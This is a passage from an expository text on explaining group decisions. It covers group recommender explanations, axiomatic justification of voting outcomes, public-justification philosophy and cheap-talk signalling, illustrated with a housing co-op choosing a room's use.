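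Wording also mattered. One repairing text said that a song "avoids misery within the group", and a participant objected that "misery" was too strong a word. The technical names of rules are poorly suited to messages for the people who lost. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Group Recommendations in High Divergence Scenarios* (Najafian, 2020) describes later work on tourism in which a program drafted explanations from the rule and crowd workers improved the wording.

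### Appealing to personality and friendship

Friends arguing about a film are more likely to point out that Claire has been looking forward to it for weeks than to mention total scores. In *Make it Personal*, Quijano-Sanchez, Sauer and colleagues (2017) built this kind of argument into HappyMovie, a Facebook application that recommended cinema films to groups of friends. The system measured each user's assertiveness with a compulsory personality test, estimated from Facebook profiles how close any two users were, and recorded how satisfied each user was with earlier group decisions.

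If each of these measures, along with the user's predicted rating of the film, has just three levels, a group of two can be in 6,561 different situations. Nobody could write a text for each, so the system assembles one from prepared phrases:

1. If it predicts that the reader would rate the film below 3.5 out of 5, it writes a text meant to persuade. Otherwise, it writes one that confirms the choice.
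2. It names up to three of the reader's closest friends who would like the film.
3. In a persuasive text only, it adds up to three assertive members who would like the film.
4. If any member is dissatisfied with past decisions, it names up to three members whose satisfaction would rise.

In a sample text, the system tells Jaime, whose predicted rating for the film is 3, that his close friend Claire will love it and "won't be talked out of it easily". It adds that Peter, who has been unhappy with the group's decisions so far, would be pleased.

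The system keeps its explanations tactful mostly by leaving things out. It never tells a reader that their opinion counted for less because they have a weak personality or because a friend doesn't trust them. If the closeness score is too low, it writes "friend" instead of "close friend". Quijano-Sanchez and colleagues reasonably wanted to avoid hurt feelings and conflict. But the recommender uses personality and trust to choose the film, so the text may omit something that influenced the decision. The researchers' alternative, a diagram, was less discreet because it showed each member's assertiveness by the size of their profile picture, with a key to explain it.

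Participants who read the full text rated how likely they were to follow the recommendation at 4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.4 without an explanation. Quijano-Sanchez and colleagues note, however, that the text's length may have contributed to the effect.

Suppose that member 4 of the co-op is close to member 2, and that the test has classified member 1 as assertive. Member 4 would read in the tactful text that a close friend would love the workshop and that member 1 is unlikely to give way. Member 4 could fairly reply that neither fact bears on whether the building should have a place to pray. The second is hardly a reason at all, since it amounts to saying that member 4 should give in because someone else won't. Such an appeal is normal and fairly harmless among friends choosing a film, but it is social pressure in a dispute over principle.

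### Setting out reasons for and against

These explanations concern ratings and people, and would read much the same if the co-op were choosing something other than workshops. *An Argumentative Framework for Generating Explainable Group Recommendations* (van Kuijk, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2023) adds the features of the options themselves. Its system links each film to its actors, directors and genres, and records or predicts each user's rating of these features on a scale from −1 to 1.

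A feature supports the film if the user rates it above zero, attacks it if the rating is below zero, and is neutral if the rating is exactly zero. In the paper's example, a user rates Tom Hanks −0.6, the director Robert Zemeckis 0.4 and a genre 0.5. The user's predicted rating for *Forrest Gump* is the average of these ratings, 0.1. The graph shows Zemeckis and the genre supporting the film and Hanks attacking it.

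The system represents a group as one invented user, whose rating of each feature is the average, lowest or highest of the members' ratings, depending on the rule used. It then draws the graph for this user.

The co-op's members rated only the four uses, so the example needs some extra numbers. Suppose members 1 to 5 rate having somewhere to make and repair things at 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and −0.3, and rate noise at −0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.9 and −0.6. The invented user then sees the workshop as follows:

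| Rule | Making and repairing | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.44, supports | −0.36, attacks |
| Lowest rating | −0.3, attacks | −0.9, attacks |
| Highest rating | 0.9, supports | 0, neutral |

Whether noise counts as a reason against the workshop therefore depends on the rule. If the rule takes the highest rating, noise is not an objection, because member 2 doesn't mind it. A list of the group's reasons depends on the rule, though it looks independent.

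The graph contains reasons for and against, but van Kuijk and colleagues' sample texts use only the reasons for. They mention one or two of the best-rated features, telling the group, for instance, that it likes drama and Tom Hanks. The reasons against would often be more useful. If the co-op learned that noise was the main objection, it could agree on quiet hours, which would help members 4 and 5 more than any defence of the total. The method is a proof of concept that no users have yet tried. Van Kuijk and colleagues acknowledge that it takes extra time and resources, and domain knowledge to connect features to options.

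Adding prayer to the list of features would not answer member 4's complaint, because prayer would only be one more number to weigh against the others.

### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals*, Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis (2026) define it for a group that receives a list of recommendations based on its members' past activity. An explanation of why film t is on the list is a set of items, each rated, bought or watched by at least one member, such that t is no longer on the list if the system deletes them and runs again. The group would read, "If you had not interacted with these items, t would not have appeared."

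A program can find such a set just by rerunning the recommender and checking the result, but the number of possible sets makes this difficult. With n past items there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, and each one requires a run. Twenty items give 1,048,575 sets. Stratigi and colleagues used people who had rated at least 50 items, and 50 items give more than a quadrillion sets.

They therefore rank the items by how likely they are to matter. An item's score is the sum of five numbers between 0 and 1: the share of the group that has interacted with it, the same share among everyone else, its average rating in each of these two populations, and its estimated influence on t. Four methods then search the ranked list:

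- **GreedyGrow** deletes the top item and reruns the recommender, then the top two, then the top three, until t disappears. It is quick, but the set may contain many items that made no difference.
- **Grow&Prune** starts from GreedyGrow's set and tries leaving out each item once, lowest score first. If t stays off the list without deleting that item, the method drops it from the explanation.
- **ExpRebuild** also starts from GreedyGrow's set. It reorders the items by how far their deletion seemed to push t down the list, then builds a new set from the top.
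- **FixedWindow** deletes blocks of 15 neighbouring items until one block removes t. It then tests the subsets of that block, smallest first.

Stratigi and colleagues tested these methods on MovieLens film ratings and Amazon product ratings. The recommender predicted each member's rating of an item and averaged the predictions. For each of 50 random groups of five, the methods had to push the top recommendation out of the top ten. The table gives the average results.

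| Method | Items named, MovieLens | Runs, MovieLens | Items named, Amazon | Runs, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyGrow | 134 | 134 | 52 | 53 |
| ExpRebuild | 55 | 160 | 33 | 84 |
| Grow&Prune | 2.9 | 265 | 12 | 105 |
| FixedWindow | 1.3 | 243 | 2.4 | 688 |

A correct explanation that lists 134 films is useless to a reader. Grow&Prune cuts the list to about three but takes twice as many runs. FixedWindow gives even shorter explanations, but it needs far more runs on the sparser Amazon data. Stratigi and colleagues also tried exhaustive search on 50 groups for which it could finish within 1,000 runs. The explanations it found averaged 1.07 items on MovieLens and 1.13 on Amazon. This selection favored easy cases, but the results suggest that a single past item is sometimes enough to account for a group's recommendation.

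A very short explanation is also likely to rest on the behaviour of very few people. Stratigi and colleagues warn that if an explanation involves only one member's activity, that member may see the system as biased or exclusionary. They measure this with a fairness score:

fairness = 1 / (ξ + σ)

σ is the standard deviation, across members, of how many of the explanation's items each has interacted with. The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. If every member has interacted with the same number of items, σ is zero and the score is at its maximum.

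The score can be higher for an explanation that points at one person than for one that draws on the whole group. If an explanation names one film, which only one of five members has rated, the counts are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is about 2.5. If it names ten films, each rated by one member, with counts of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the score is only about 1.6. Stratigi and colleagues advise reading the score alongside the length of the explanation. On MovieLens, FixedWindow had the best average score, about 1.9, but its explanations named only 1.3 films on average, so the result is weak evidence that they spare individuals. None of the tests involved readers, so nobody knows how a real group would react.

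### When a counterfactual points at a person

The co-op has no viewing history to delete, so the nearest equivalent is to remove one member's ratings and add up the rest.

| Ratings removed | Workshop | Reading room | Prayer room | Playroom | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 21 | 22 | 18 | 20 | Reading room |
| Member 2 | 21 | 23 | 17 | 20 | Reading room |
| Member 3 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 19 | Workshop |
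| Member 4 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 25 | Workshop |
| Member 5 | 28 | 22 | 16 | 20 | Workshop |

"Without member 1, you would have had the reading room" is true, short and easy to check, but it would make members 4 and 5 blame member 1 for the lack of a quiet room. The blame would be arbitrary, because the same sentence is true of member 2. Member 3 rated the workshop 8 but would escape blame because they also rated the reading room 6.

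The loan applicant from the bank example would welcome a counterfactual, because it tells her what to change before she applies again. In a group, the change would be to somebody's honest opinion or their presence in the group. The co-op could phrase the explanation in other ways, but each has a drawback.

The message could leave out the name and say, "Without one of the workshop's supporters, the reading room would have won." This protects member 1 a little, but the statement is true of only two of the three supporters, and the members cannot check it without seeing the ratings. They may also start guessing which supporter it refers to.

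An explanation can avoid blaming anyone by giving only the margin, as in "The workshop won by 3 points. If it had scored four fewer, you would have had the reading room." Members learn how close the result was, but not which preferences produced it. Those who expect to vote again also learn how much they would have had to exaggerate their preferences to change the result.

The explanation could spread the change evenly by saying, "If all five of you had rated the reading room one point higher, it would have won by 32 to 30." This would raise the fairness score because every member contributes equally. But the message describes five changes when one would do, and nobody would recognise the situation as a real alternative.

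The system could write to each member about their own ratings only. Member 4 would learn that no rating of theirs could have made the prayer room win, since they had already given it a 10. They would also learn that rating the reading room 10 and the workshop 1 would have made the reading room win by 30 to 29. This avoids blaming other members, but it shows Member 4 how to rate strategically, by reporting false preferences to influence the decision.

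Finally, the message could keep the members' ratings the same and describe the result under a different rule, as in "If we had avoided the lowest ratings instead of adding them up, you would have had the reading room." Members would then argue about the rule, which members 4 and 5 have good reason to object to. But this message does not show how the ratings led to the workshop, and it may reopen a choice that the co-op had settled. If the members agreed on the rule in advance, the margin is probably the best thing to mention, because they can learn that the result was close without learning whom to blame.

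### What each kind of content needs

| Content | What the system needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence stating the rule | The rule and the options' scores | Members accept the rule |
| How each member fares | Every member's ratings and a way to measure loss | Small groups that share their ratings, or groups that decide together often |
| Repairing text | The reader's own rating and a true reason for favouring others | Someone lost on a matter of taste |
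| Reassuring text | Evidence that every member likes the choice | The group really agrees |
| Tactful text | Personality tests, friendship data and a record of past satisfaction | Friends choosing entertainment |
| Argument graph | The options' features and members' ratings of them | Members could fix or bargain over a feature, such as noise |
| Counterfactual | The ability to rerun the decision on changed inputs | The result was close, or nobody can see inside the system |

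A message can combine several of these. The co-op's message might read, "The workshop has the highest total, 30 against 27 for the reading room. It is the first choice of three members, and two members rated it 2. If the workshop had scored four points fewer, you would have gotten the reading room." This is all true, and the system can write it from the ratings and the rule alone. Member 5 might accept it, but Member 4 can check every number and still object to scoring worship at all.

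## Justifying a decision from principles members accept

Member 4 objects to the rule, so repeating the totals will not help. Instead of starting from a rule, one method from voting theory derives the outcome step by step from principles the members accept, such as counting everyone's vote alike. These principles are called axioms. In *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, Boixel and Endriss (2020) call the result a justification. It consists of a set of axioms and an explanation of why, given the members' preferences, those axioms allow no other outcome.

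The method normally uses only the order in which each member ranks the options. The co-op's ratings give these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Workshop | Playroom | Reading room | Prayer room |
| 4 | Prayer room | Reading room | Workshop | Playroom |
| 5 | Playroom | Reading room | Prayer room | Workshop |

Suppose the members accept the majority principle, that an option must win if more than half of them rank it first. Three of the five rank the workshop first, so it must win. This argument takes one step and requires no adding up.

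Now suppose they instead accept the principle that the group should protect its worst-off member. For rankings, this means choosing the option whose lowest place on anyone's list is highest. The workshop, the prayer room and the playroom each come last on someone's list, but nobody puts the reading room below third, so it must win.

Both arguments are valid, but no rule could satisfy both principles on these rankings, so the co-op would have to give up one of them.

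### Building an argument in smaller steps

Often no option has a majority of first places, or the members want reasons that are easier to accept than the majority principle. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, break the argument into smaller steps. In their example, two voters rank three options a, b, c, and a third voter ranks them c, b, a. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each list, so it picks a, with 4 points against 3 for b. A rule that picks the option with the fewest last places would choose b. To defend a, Cailloux and Endriss imagine a system that asks the user three questions:

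1. If only the first voter took part, should a win?
2. If only the other two took part, whose rankings are exact opposites, should all three options tie?
3. If one group would accept any of the options and another wants a, should a win when the two groups vote together?

Anyone who answers yes to all three has agreed that option a should win. The third question relies on a principle called reinforcement. If two separate groups each have a set of winners and some options are in both sets, those options should win when the groups vote together.

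Cailloux and Endriss also proved that a program can build an argument of this kind for every outcome of the Borda rule. That covers the co-op, because the workshop beats the playroom by 10 Borda points to 9. The program invents an election with an obvious winner and shows that it matches the real one:

1. Make four copies of the co-op's rankings, 20 in all. Copying everyone equally should not change the winner.
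2. Invent six elections with two voters each. In one, both voters put the workshop first and disagree about everything else. In two, the voters swap the workshop and the playroom in the top two places, so those uses should tie. In three, the voters have opposite orders for the workshop, playroom and reading room and both put the prayer room last, so the top three should tie. Only the workshop is among the winners every time.
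3. Invent five elections with four voters each, in which the same order rotates until every use has held every place once. All four uses should tie.
4. Combine these elections. By reinforcement, the workshop wins among the 32 invented voters.
5. Compare the two large elections. For every pair of uses, the margin among the 32 invented voters equals the margin among the 20 copies. The workshop leads the playroom by 12 votes in both, for example. Elections with identical margins should have the same winner, so the workshop wins in the co-op.

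This argument is valid, but member 4 has little reason to care about the opinions of 32 invented voters. Boixel and Endriss do not allow such voters in their justifications, and consider this restriction reasonable when the reader is a human user.

### How a program searches for a justification

Cailloux and Endriss's program handles one rule. Boixel and Endriss's program works with any list of principles that someone can state precisely enough. Its inputs are the members' rankings, the outcome to justify and the principles. It then takes these steps:

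1. **List the possible elections.** In the co-op, each of the five members could submit any of 24 rankings or stay away, which makes 25⁵ − 1 = 9,765,624 elections. Each could end in any of 15 results, counting ties.
2. **Write out the instances of each principle.** An instance is what the principle requires in one particular case. "With the co-op's actual rankings, the workshop must be the only winner" is an instance of the majority principle.
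3. **Add a contrary requirement.** The program assumes that the result is something other than the workshop.
4. **Look for a contradiction.** If some assignment of winners to elections meets every requirement, the principles leave room for another result. The program reports that it cannot justify the workshop, and stops.
5. **Reduce the contradiction.** If no assignment works, the program looks for a set of requirements that conflict with each other and would stop conflicting if any one of them were missing. Computer scientists call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Without the contrary requirement, what remains is the explanation.
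6. **Check the principles against each other.** At least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles used. Otherwise, the program could "justify" any result from principles that contradict each other.

Because of the last check, Boixel and Endriss could prove that one set of principles never justifies two different outcomes for the same rankings. Different sets of principles can justify different outcomes, as the majority and worst-off principles do in the co-op.

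The program's raw output is a list of logical constraints, which few people would want to read. *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* (Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, 2022) shows how to arrange the constraints into an ordered proof. *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions* (Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, 2022) presents an online tool built on this work. Users enter the rankings, choose an outcome and mark which principles they would accept. The tool then shows the proof one step at a time, beside a table of the results still possible in each election mentioned so far. The proof is complete when the chosen outcome is the only one left for the rankings the users entered.

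In their example, five sommeliers rank three Italian wines. Two of them rank Chianti first, Brunello second and Amarone third. The other three each have a different ranking: Brunello, Amarone, Chianti; Brunello, Chianti, Amarone; and Amarone, Chianti, Brunello. Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two. The Condorcet principle requires that an option that beats every other one head to head be the only winner, so it justifies Chianti in one step.

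Other principles justify a tie between Chianti and Brunello. We can split the group in two, starting with a pair made up of one of the two sommeliers who put Chianti first and the one who ranks Brunello, Chianti, Amarone. Both prefer Brunello to Amarone, so Amarone should not win between them. Chianti and Brunello swap first and second place in their rankings, so those two wines should tie. Among the other three sommeliers, each wine comes first once, second once and third once, so all three wines should tie. By reinforcement, the full group's winners are the wines that win in both subgroups, Brunello and Chianti.

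A language model could rewrite the argument in ordinary language, which such models do well. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) combines constraint reasoning with language models to explain why an optimisation program produced one result and not another. For a group decision, it would probably be safest for the solver to find the steps and the model only to phrase them. The model could still misstate a principle, but anyone could compare its text with the solver's proof.

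### When there is nothing to find

Sometimes the principles are too weak to justify a decision. If the co-op accepted only that an option should lose when everyone prefers the same alternative, every use could still win, because the five members disagree about which of any two uses is better.

Sometimes the rankings are too evenly balanced to justify a single winner. Boixel and Endriss examined all 216 possible elections with three voters and three options, using seven principles. In 12 of them, each option loses to another head to head. The options' positions are perfectly symmetrical, and the program could justify only a three-way tie. In the other 204, one option beats both others head to head, and the program could justify only that option.

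A program may also stop searching before it finds a justification that exists. The online tool, for example, limits search depth and time.

### Computing cost and length

With three voters and three options, Boixel and Endriss's program took between 5 and 30 minutes on a desktop computer to find all the minimal justifications of one outcome. It took longest when no justification existed. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) describes a program that starts with the actual rankings and explores related elections as needed, instead of writing out every instance of the principles at the start. The experiments used 180 elections with four options and five to eight voters, so the co-op is within the range they covered.

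Finding a justification can be slow for larger groups, even with better programming. In *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions*, Boixel and de Haan (2021) proved that no method can find or check justifications quickly in every case. Checking matters to a member who distrusts the system. Both tasks become fast if the program has every instance of the principles written out and each instance concerns a single election. The majority and worst-off principles meet the second condition because each can be applied directly to the group's actual rankings, but reinforcement does not because it connects several elections.

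A justification can also be too long to read. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Voting*, proved that a program can explain any Borda outcome in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the number of options, regardless of the number of voters. Their explanation of a mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than their explanation of an election with eight.

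They also proved that, for almost any large set of rankings, no argument from these principles can be much shorter. The Borda result depends on the head-to-head margins, and m options have m(m − 1)/2 of them. Each obvious election in the argument gives only limited information about those margins. If the argument uses too few of these elections, some other rule will give the obvious result in all of them but pick a different winner in the real election, so the argument does not establish the winner. For approval voting, and for choosing the option with the most first places, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of options.

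With four possible uses of a room there are 6 margins, one for each pair, so the explanation is short enough to read. Peters and colleagues also consider a system that used the Borda rule to decide which of several hundred charities should receive a food donation. With 300 charities there would be 44,850 margins, and the explanation would be too long to read.

### Why a justification does not describe the rule

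A system can choose the workshop by adding up ratings and then defend the choice with the majority principle. The defence is valid, but it does not explain how the system reached its decision, and adding up ratings sometimes violates the majority principle. For example, if three members rate option X 6 and option Y 5, while two rate X 1 and Y 10, a majority prefers X, but Y wins by 35 to 20.

The co-op was close to such a case. If member 5 had used the whole rating scale, the additive rule would have picked the playroom, even though every member's ranking stayed the same. The majority argument for the workshop would have been just as sound, so a member who had heard only that argument would expect the workshop to win in both cases.

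Other methods explain the result in terms of the rule itself. In *Learning to Explain Voting Rules*, Kang, Han and Xia (2023) train decision trees, which are short sequences of questions, to reproduce the results of complicated voting rules. In *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2024) look for part of the voters' rankings that is enough to guarantee the winner under the rule. Both kinds of explanation can help a member see how the rule works, but neither gives a reason to adopt it. Peters and colleagues similarly argue that showing voters each step of the calculation lets them check that the system applied the rule correctly but is unlikely to convince them that the decision was good.

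The co-op could use both kinds of statement if it keeps them separate: "The system added up your ratings, and the workshop had the highest total. It is also the first choice of more than half of you." Without the word "also", members could mistake the second sentence for the reason for the system's choice. If they want the majority principle to be the reason, they need a rule that always satisfies it.

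Boixel and Endriss suggest a procedure in which the principles that justify a decision are also the ones used to make it. The group ranks principles from most to least convincing before it has any decisions to make. For each decision, the program finds which sets of principles justify an outcome, and the group adopts the outcome with the best set, meaning the one whose least convincing principle ranks highest. If the co-op had ranked protecting the worst-off above majority support, it would get the reading room.

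### What the argument can do for someone who rejects a principle

A justification is conditional on the member accepting its principles. Member 4 must accept the workshop if they accept the majority principle, but otherwise the argument gives them no reason to. Because a minimal explanation contains no unnecessary steps, rejecting any one step defeats the whole argument.

Cailloux and Endriss suggest that the system could then try another argument for the same outcome. Boixel and Endriss's experiment gives some idea of how often another argument would be available. In all 204 elections with a head-to-head winner, the Condorcet principle justifies that winner in one step. Without it, the program still found arguments from the other six principles in 168 elections. In the remaining 36, it found no argument for a voter who rejected the Condorcet principle. The experiment covered only elections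 with three voters and three options, and it did not test how many people would find the arguments convincing.

In the co-op's case, the other argument, which uses 32 invented voters, would not help member 4, because it also treats the four uses as interchangeable. If the prayer room and the workshop swapped places on every list, they would swap results too. Voting theorists call this neutrality. Member 4 disputes it because they think a place to pray has a claim on the group that a workshop doesn't.

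The co-op could add a principle that favours prayer, such as that the prayer room wins if anyone ranks it first. The program could then justify the prayer room in one step, but members 1, 2 and 3 would reject that principle as firmly as member 4 rejects the majority principle. A narrower principle, that the prayer room wins if a member has nowhere else to pray, might persuade more people. But the program could not apply it, because rankings do not show why anyone wants a room.

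The members can also argue about the principle itself. Cailloux and Endriss show how a system could support this by finding an election in which two sets of principles lead to different winners. One of their examples, based on an argument by the voting theorist Peter Fishburn, has 101 voters and nine options. One option beats every other by 51 votes to 50, but nobody ranks it first and 19 people rank it last. Another option is the first choice of 50 people, and nobody ranks it below fifth. Many people would feel the second option should win, which counts against the Condorcet principle. The example with X and Y similarly counts against the majority principle. If Y wins, three people get an option they rated one point below X, and if X wins, two people get an option they rated nine points below Y. Member 4, who rated the prayer room 10 and the workshop 2, could reasonably bring this up.

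Such examples may change people's minds, but they cannot settle the matter. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) notes that even voting specialists have not agreed on a best procedure, and proposes a way to choose a voting rule from people's opinions about the criteria it should meet. The argument for this method is that only it satisfies five further axioms, but a dissenter could reject those too. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies axioms to explanations of how a group elected a committee, and treats most of them as sanity checks. An explanation that violates one is probably misleading or hard to interpret, but an explanation that satisfies it is still open to dispute.

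There is little evidence on how ordinary people respond to step-by-step justifications. According to the meta-review on NeurIPS's website, reviewers of Peters and colleagues' *Explainable Voting* (2020) disagreed about whether users would accept the axioms without hesitation. Some thought that users without strong views on axioms might prefer to hear that the rule has reasonable properties and then see the scores. *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) compared arguments written by crowd workers with automatic ones based on desirable features of voting methods. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) distinguishes these automatic explanations from the work on axioms because they used features such as scores. The online tool asks users to rate how clear and convincing each justification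 is, but Boixel, Endriss and Nardi presented it without any results from those ratings.

Even so, a justification gives member 4 something more precise to object to than a total of 30. Member 4 can dispute the sentence saying that an option must win if more than half of the members rank it first, and propose an exception for religious duties. If the others accept the exception, they can no longer use that sentence to defend the workshop. If they refuse, they will have to explain to member 4 why a majority should decide even when religious duties are involved.

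## Giving everyone one explanation or each member a different one

Members 4 and 5 both rated the workshop 2, but member 5 just wanted a playroom, while member 4 objects to deciding by ratings at all. A message that addresses one member's reason may be useless to the other, and members 1, 2 and 3 hardly need an explanation. The system can send one common explanation to everyone or write a tailored explanation for each member or subgroup.

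Tailoring lets the system answer each member's question in terms that member understands. With a common explanation, members can discuss the decision from the same starting point, without wondering what the others heard. A common explanation also makes some kinds of deception harder, because it is difficult to flatter two opposing factions in one message.

Tailoring explanations can be innocent. In *Intrigue* (2003), Ardissono, Goy and colleagues described a tourist guide for mixed groups visiting the area around Turin. The system divided a group into subgroups, such as children and people with impaired mobility, and gave separate reasons for each. It might recommend a palace to the children as eye-catching and easy to understand, and to the adults for its history. The reasons appeared together, so anyone could see the reasons given for the others, and they didn't conflict, since a palace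 can be both eye-catching and historic. The co-op's case is harder because some members won and others lost.

### Whether people need to share their reasons

Political philosophers have a similar disagreement about how a state can justify using force on citizens who differ about religion and morality. Many accept a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states roughly as follows: a coercive law is publicly justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient for someone if it has some support and nothing defeats it.

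Consensus theorists say citizens must justify laws with reasons that everyone can share, or at least assess by common standards. Convergence theorists say each citizen may have a different reason for accepting a law, including a religious one. The encyclopedia compares convergence to a trade. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, each has a good reason to swap, and neither has to know the other's reason.

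The entry sorts reasons by how much other people must accept:

- **Intelligible:** others can see that it is a good reason for you by your standards, even if they reject those standards.
- **Accessible:** others can see that it is a good reason for you by standards that everyone shares.
- **Shareable:** by shared standards, it is a good reason for everyone.

Member 4 could offer a reason of each kind. "My faith requires me to pray" is intelligible to an atheist. "I have nowhere else in the building to pray" is probably accessible, because everyone understands what it is to lack a place for something important. "We should not leave any member without something they need" might be shareable, and is the most likely to persuade members 1, 2 and 3.

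The philosopher John Rawls is the best-known source for the consensus view. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he describes public justification as "argument addressed to others" that starts from premises the speaker accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept, and reaches conclusions of the same kind. He allows citizens to use religious arguments in political debate if, in due course, they also give political reasons strong enough to support the same conclusion. Rawls applied these demands to fundamental political questions and exempted the internal life of churches, universities and firms. His theory therefore doesn't cover a co-op's spare room and can help here only by analogy.

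In the encyclopedia entry, Kevin Vallier, himself a convergence theorist, reads Rawls as combining both views. Citizens first agree on a conception of justice for shared reasons, and then each connects it to their own beliefs. Jonathan Quong built his theory on the shared reasons, and Gerald Gaus built his on each citizen's own reasons.

Quong objects that convergence permits manipulation. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham sets out the argument with two citizens, Alf and Betty. They support the same law, each for a reason drawn from a doctrine the other thinks false. Alf must then believe that Betty has no good reason to support it. If he presents the law as justified to her anyway, he takes advantage of what he regards as her mistake.

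Billingham replies that a false belief can still be justified. Aristotle had good grounds, given what he knew, for thinking that the sun went round the earth. Someone who rejects the authority of the Torah can still see that a Jewish friend has a reason not to eat pork. So Alf can sincerely think that Betty has a reason, provided that it follows from her own beliefs, updated with easily available information and corrected for obvious errors. Alf does manipulate Betty, however, if he tailors his explanation to a factual mistake that he knows is behind her support for the law.

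*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, which defends the consensus side, accepts that private individuals can respectfully offer each other reasons they do not themselves accept. It quotes Gaus's example of discussing property rules with a colleague whose moral theory he rejects but considers well supported, and telling her which rule her theory favours. But the paper argues that public officials, like trustees, should act on grounds that everyone can examine, because the power they use belongs to all citizens together. An official who admits that she does not believe her own argument is being honest but may still be manipulating people.

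An AI system that decides for a co-op is much more like the official than like Alf. It uses authority that all five members gave it, so all five should be able to examine the same account of why it chose the workshop. They may still have different reasons for accepting the result. Member 1 wants a workshop, and member 5 might accept one because the group agreed on the rule beforehand.

But tailoring cannot supply a reason that a member lacks. On the convergence view, the justification fails if even one member lacks a sufficient reason, and member 4 may lack one. Critics call this the empty set objection, arguing that few laws will survive if people can reject them on so many different grounds. Gaus answers that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule. In the co-op, the system could ask member 4 whether a workshop is better than an empty room. Member 4 might well say yes, but the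 same reasoning would justify the reading room equally well.

### When a public message is easier to believe

A tailored message may give an excellent reason and still be useless if the reader has no grounds to believe it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a speaker who knows a fact and makes claims about it to two audiences. The claims are "cheap talk": making them does not in itself harm or bind the speaker, and the audiences cannot check them. Each audience then acts on what it believes, and the speaker cares what both do.

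Members can't check an AI system's explanation if they can't see the ratings or the program. Even if the software has no stake in how they react, the company that runs it often does, and can decide what the software writes.

Suppose a company's system makes many decisions for the co-op, and the company knows that its rule favours either the workshop faction (members 1, 2 and 3) or the quiet faction (members 4 and 5). Each faction should keep using the system only if the rule favours it. The company earns 3 from a favoured faction that stays. It earns only 1 from a faction that stays by mistake, because that faction will eventually find out and leave, and nothing from one that leaves now. If the rule in fact favours the workshop faction, a public announcement has these results:

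| Public announcement | Workshop faction | Quiet faction | Company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rule favours the workshop faction" (true) | Stays: 3 | Leaves: 0 | 3 |
| "The rule favours the quiet faction" (false) | Leaves: 0 | Stays by mistake: 1 | 1 |

The company earns more by telling the truth, and this also holds if the rule favours the quiet faction, so everyone can believe its public announcement. In private, the company would do best to tell each faction that the rule favours that faction, earning 3 + 1 = 4 if both believed it. Since the company would say this whatever the truth was, neither faction should believe it.

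Farrell and Gibbons use the term "mutual discipline" for cases where each audience's presence keeps the speaker honest with the other. A company is in a similar position if it wants bond-raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor. Neither group can trust what the company tells it privately, but both may be able to trust a public statement.

The general conditions are short. Call the two possible facts state 1 and state 2. Let v₁ be what the speaker gains in state 1 if the first audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, and let v₂ be the same gain in state 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be the gains from the second audience. A negative number means that the speaker would rather deceive that audience. Then an honest message is believable:

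- in private to the first audience if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0
- in private to the second audience if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0
- in public if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

In the example, v₁ is 3 and v₂ is −1, while w₁ is −1 and w₂ is 3. Both private conditions fail, but both sums are 2, so the public message works.

A second audience can also give a speaker a reason to lie. Suppose the company knows whether the workshop decision was close. If it was, the quiet faction will demand a rerun, and the workshop faction should wait before buying heavy machinery. The company gains 2 if the workshop faction makes the right decision about the machinery, but loses 3 if there is a rerun. In private, it would tell the workshop faction the truth. In public, admitting that the result was close would bring 2 − 3 = −1, while falsely calling it clear would bring 0. The company would therefore call every result clear, and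 nobody would learn anything from the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that letters of recommendation work similarly, since the writer may be less frank if the candidate will read the letter.

If a rerun cost the company only 1, telling the truth publicly would bring it 2 − 1 = 1, and both factions could believe the message. The quiet faction could not have trusted a private message, but the workshop faction's presence would keep the company honest. The table gives illustrative numbers for all five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish.

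| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Where an honest message is believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | In public, and in private to either audience |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 2 | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | In public, and in private to the first audience |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | In public only |
| Subversion | 2, 2 | −3, 3 | −1, 5 | In private to the first audience only |
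| No communication | 1, −2 | −2, 1 | −1, −1 | Nowhere |

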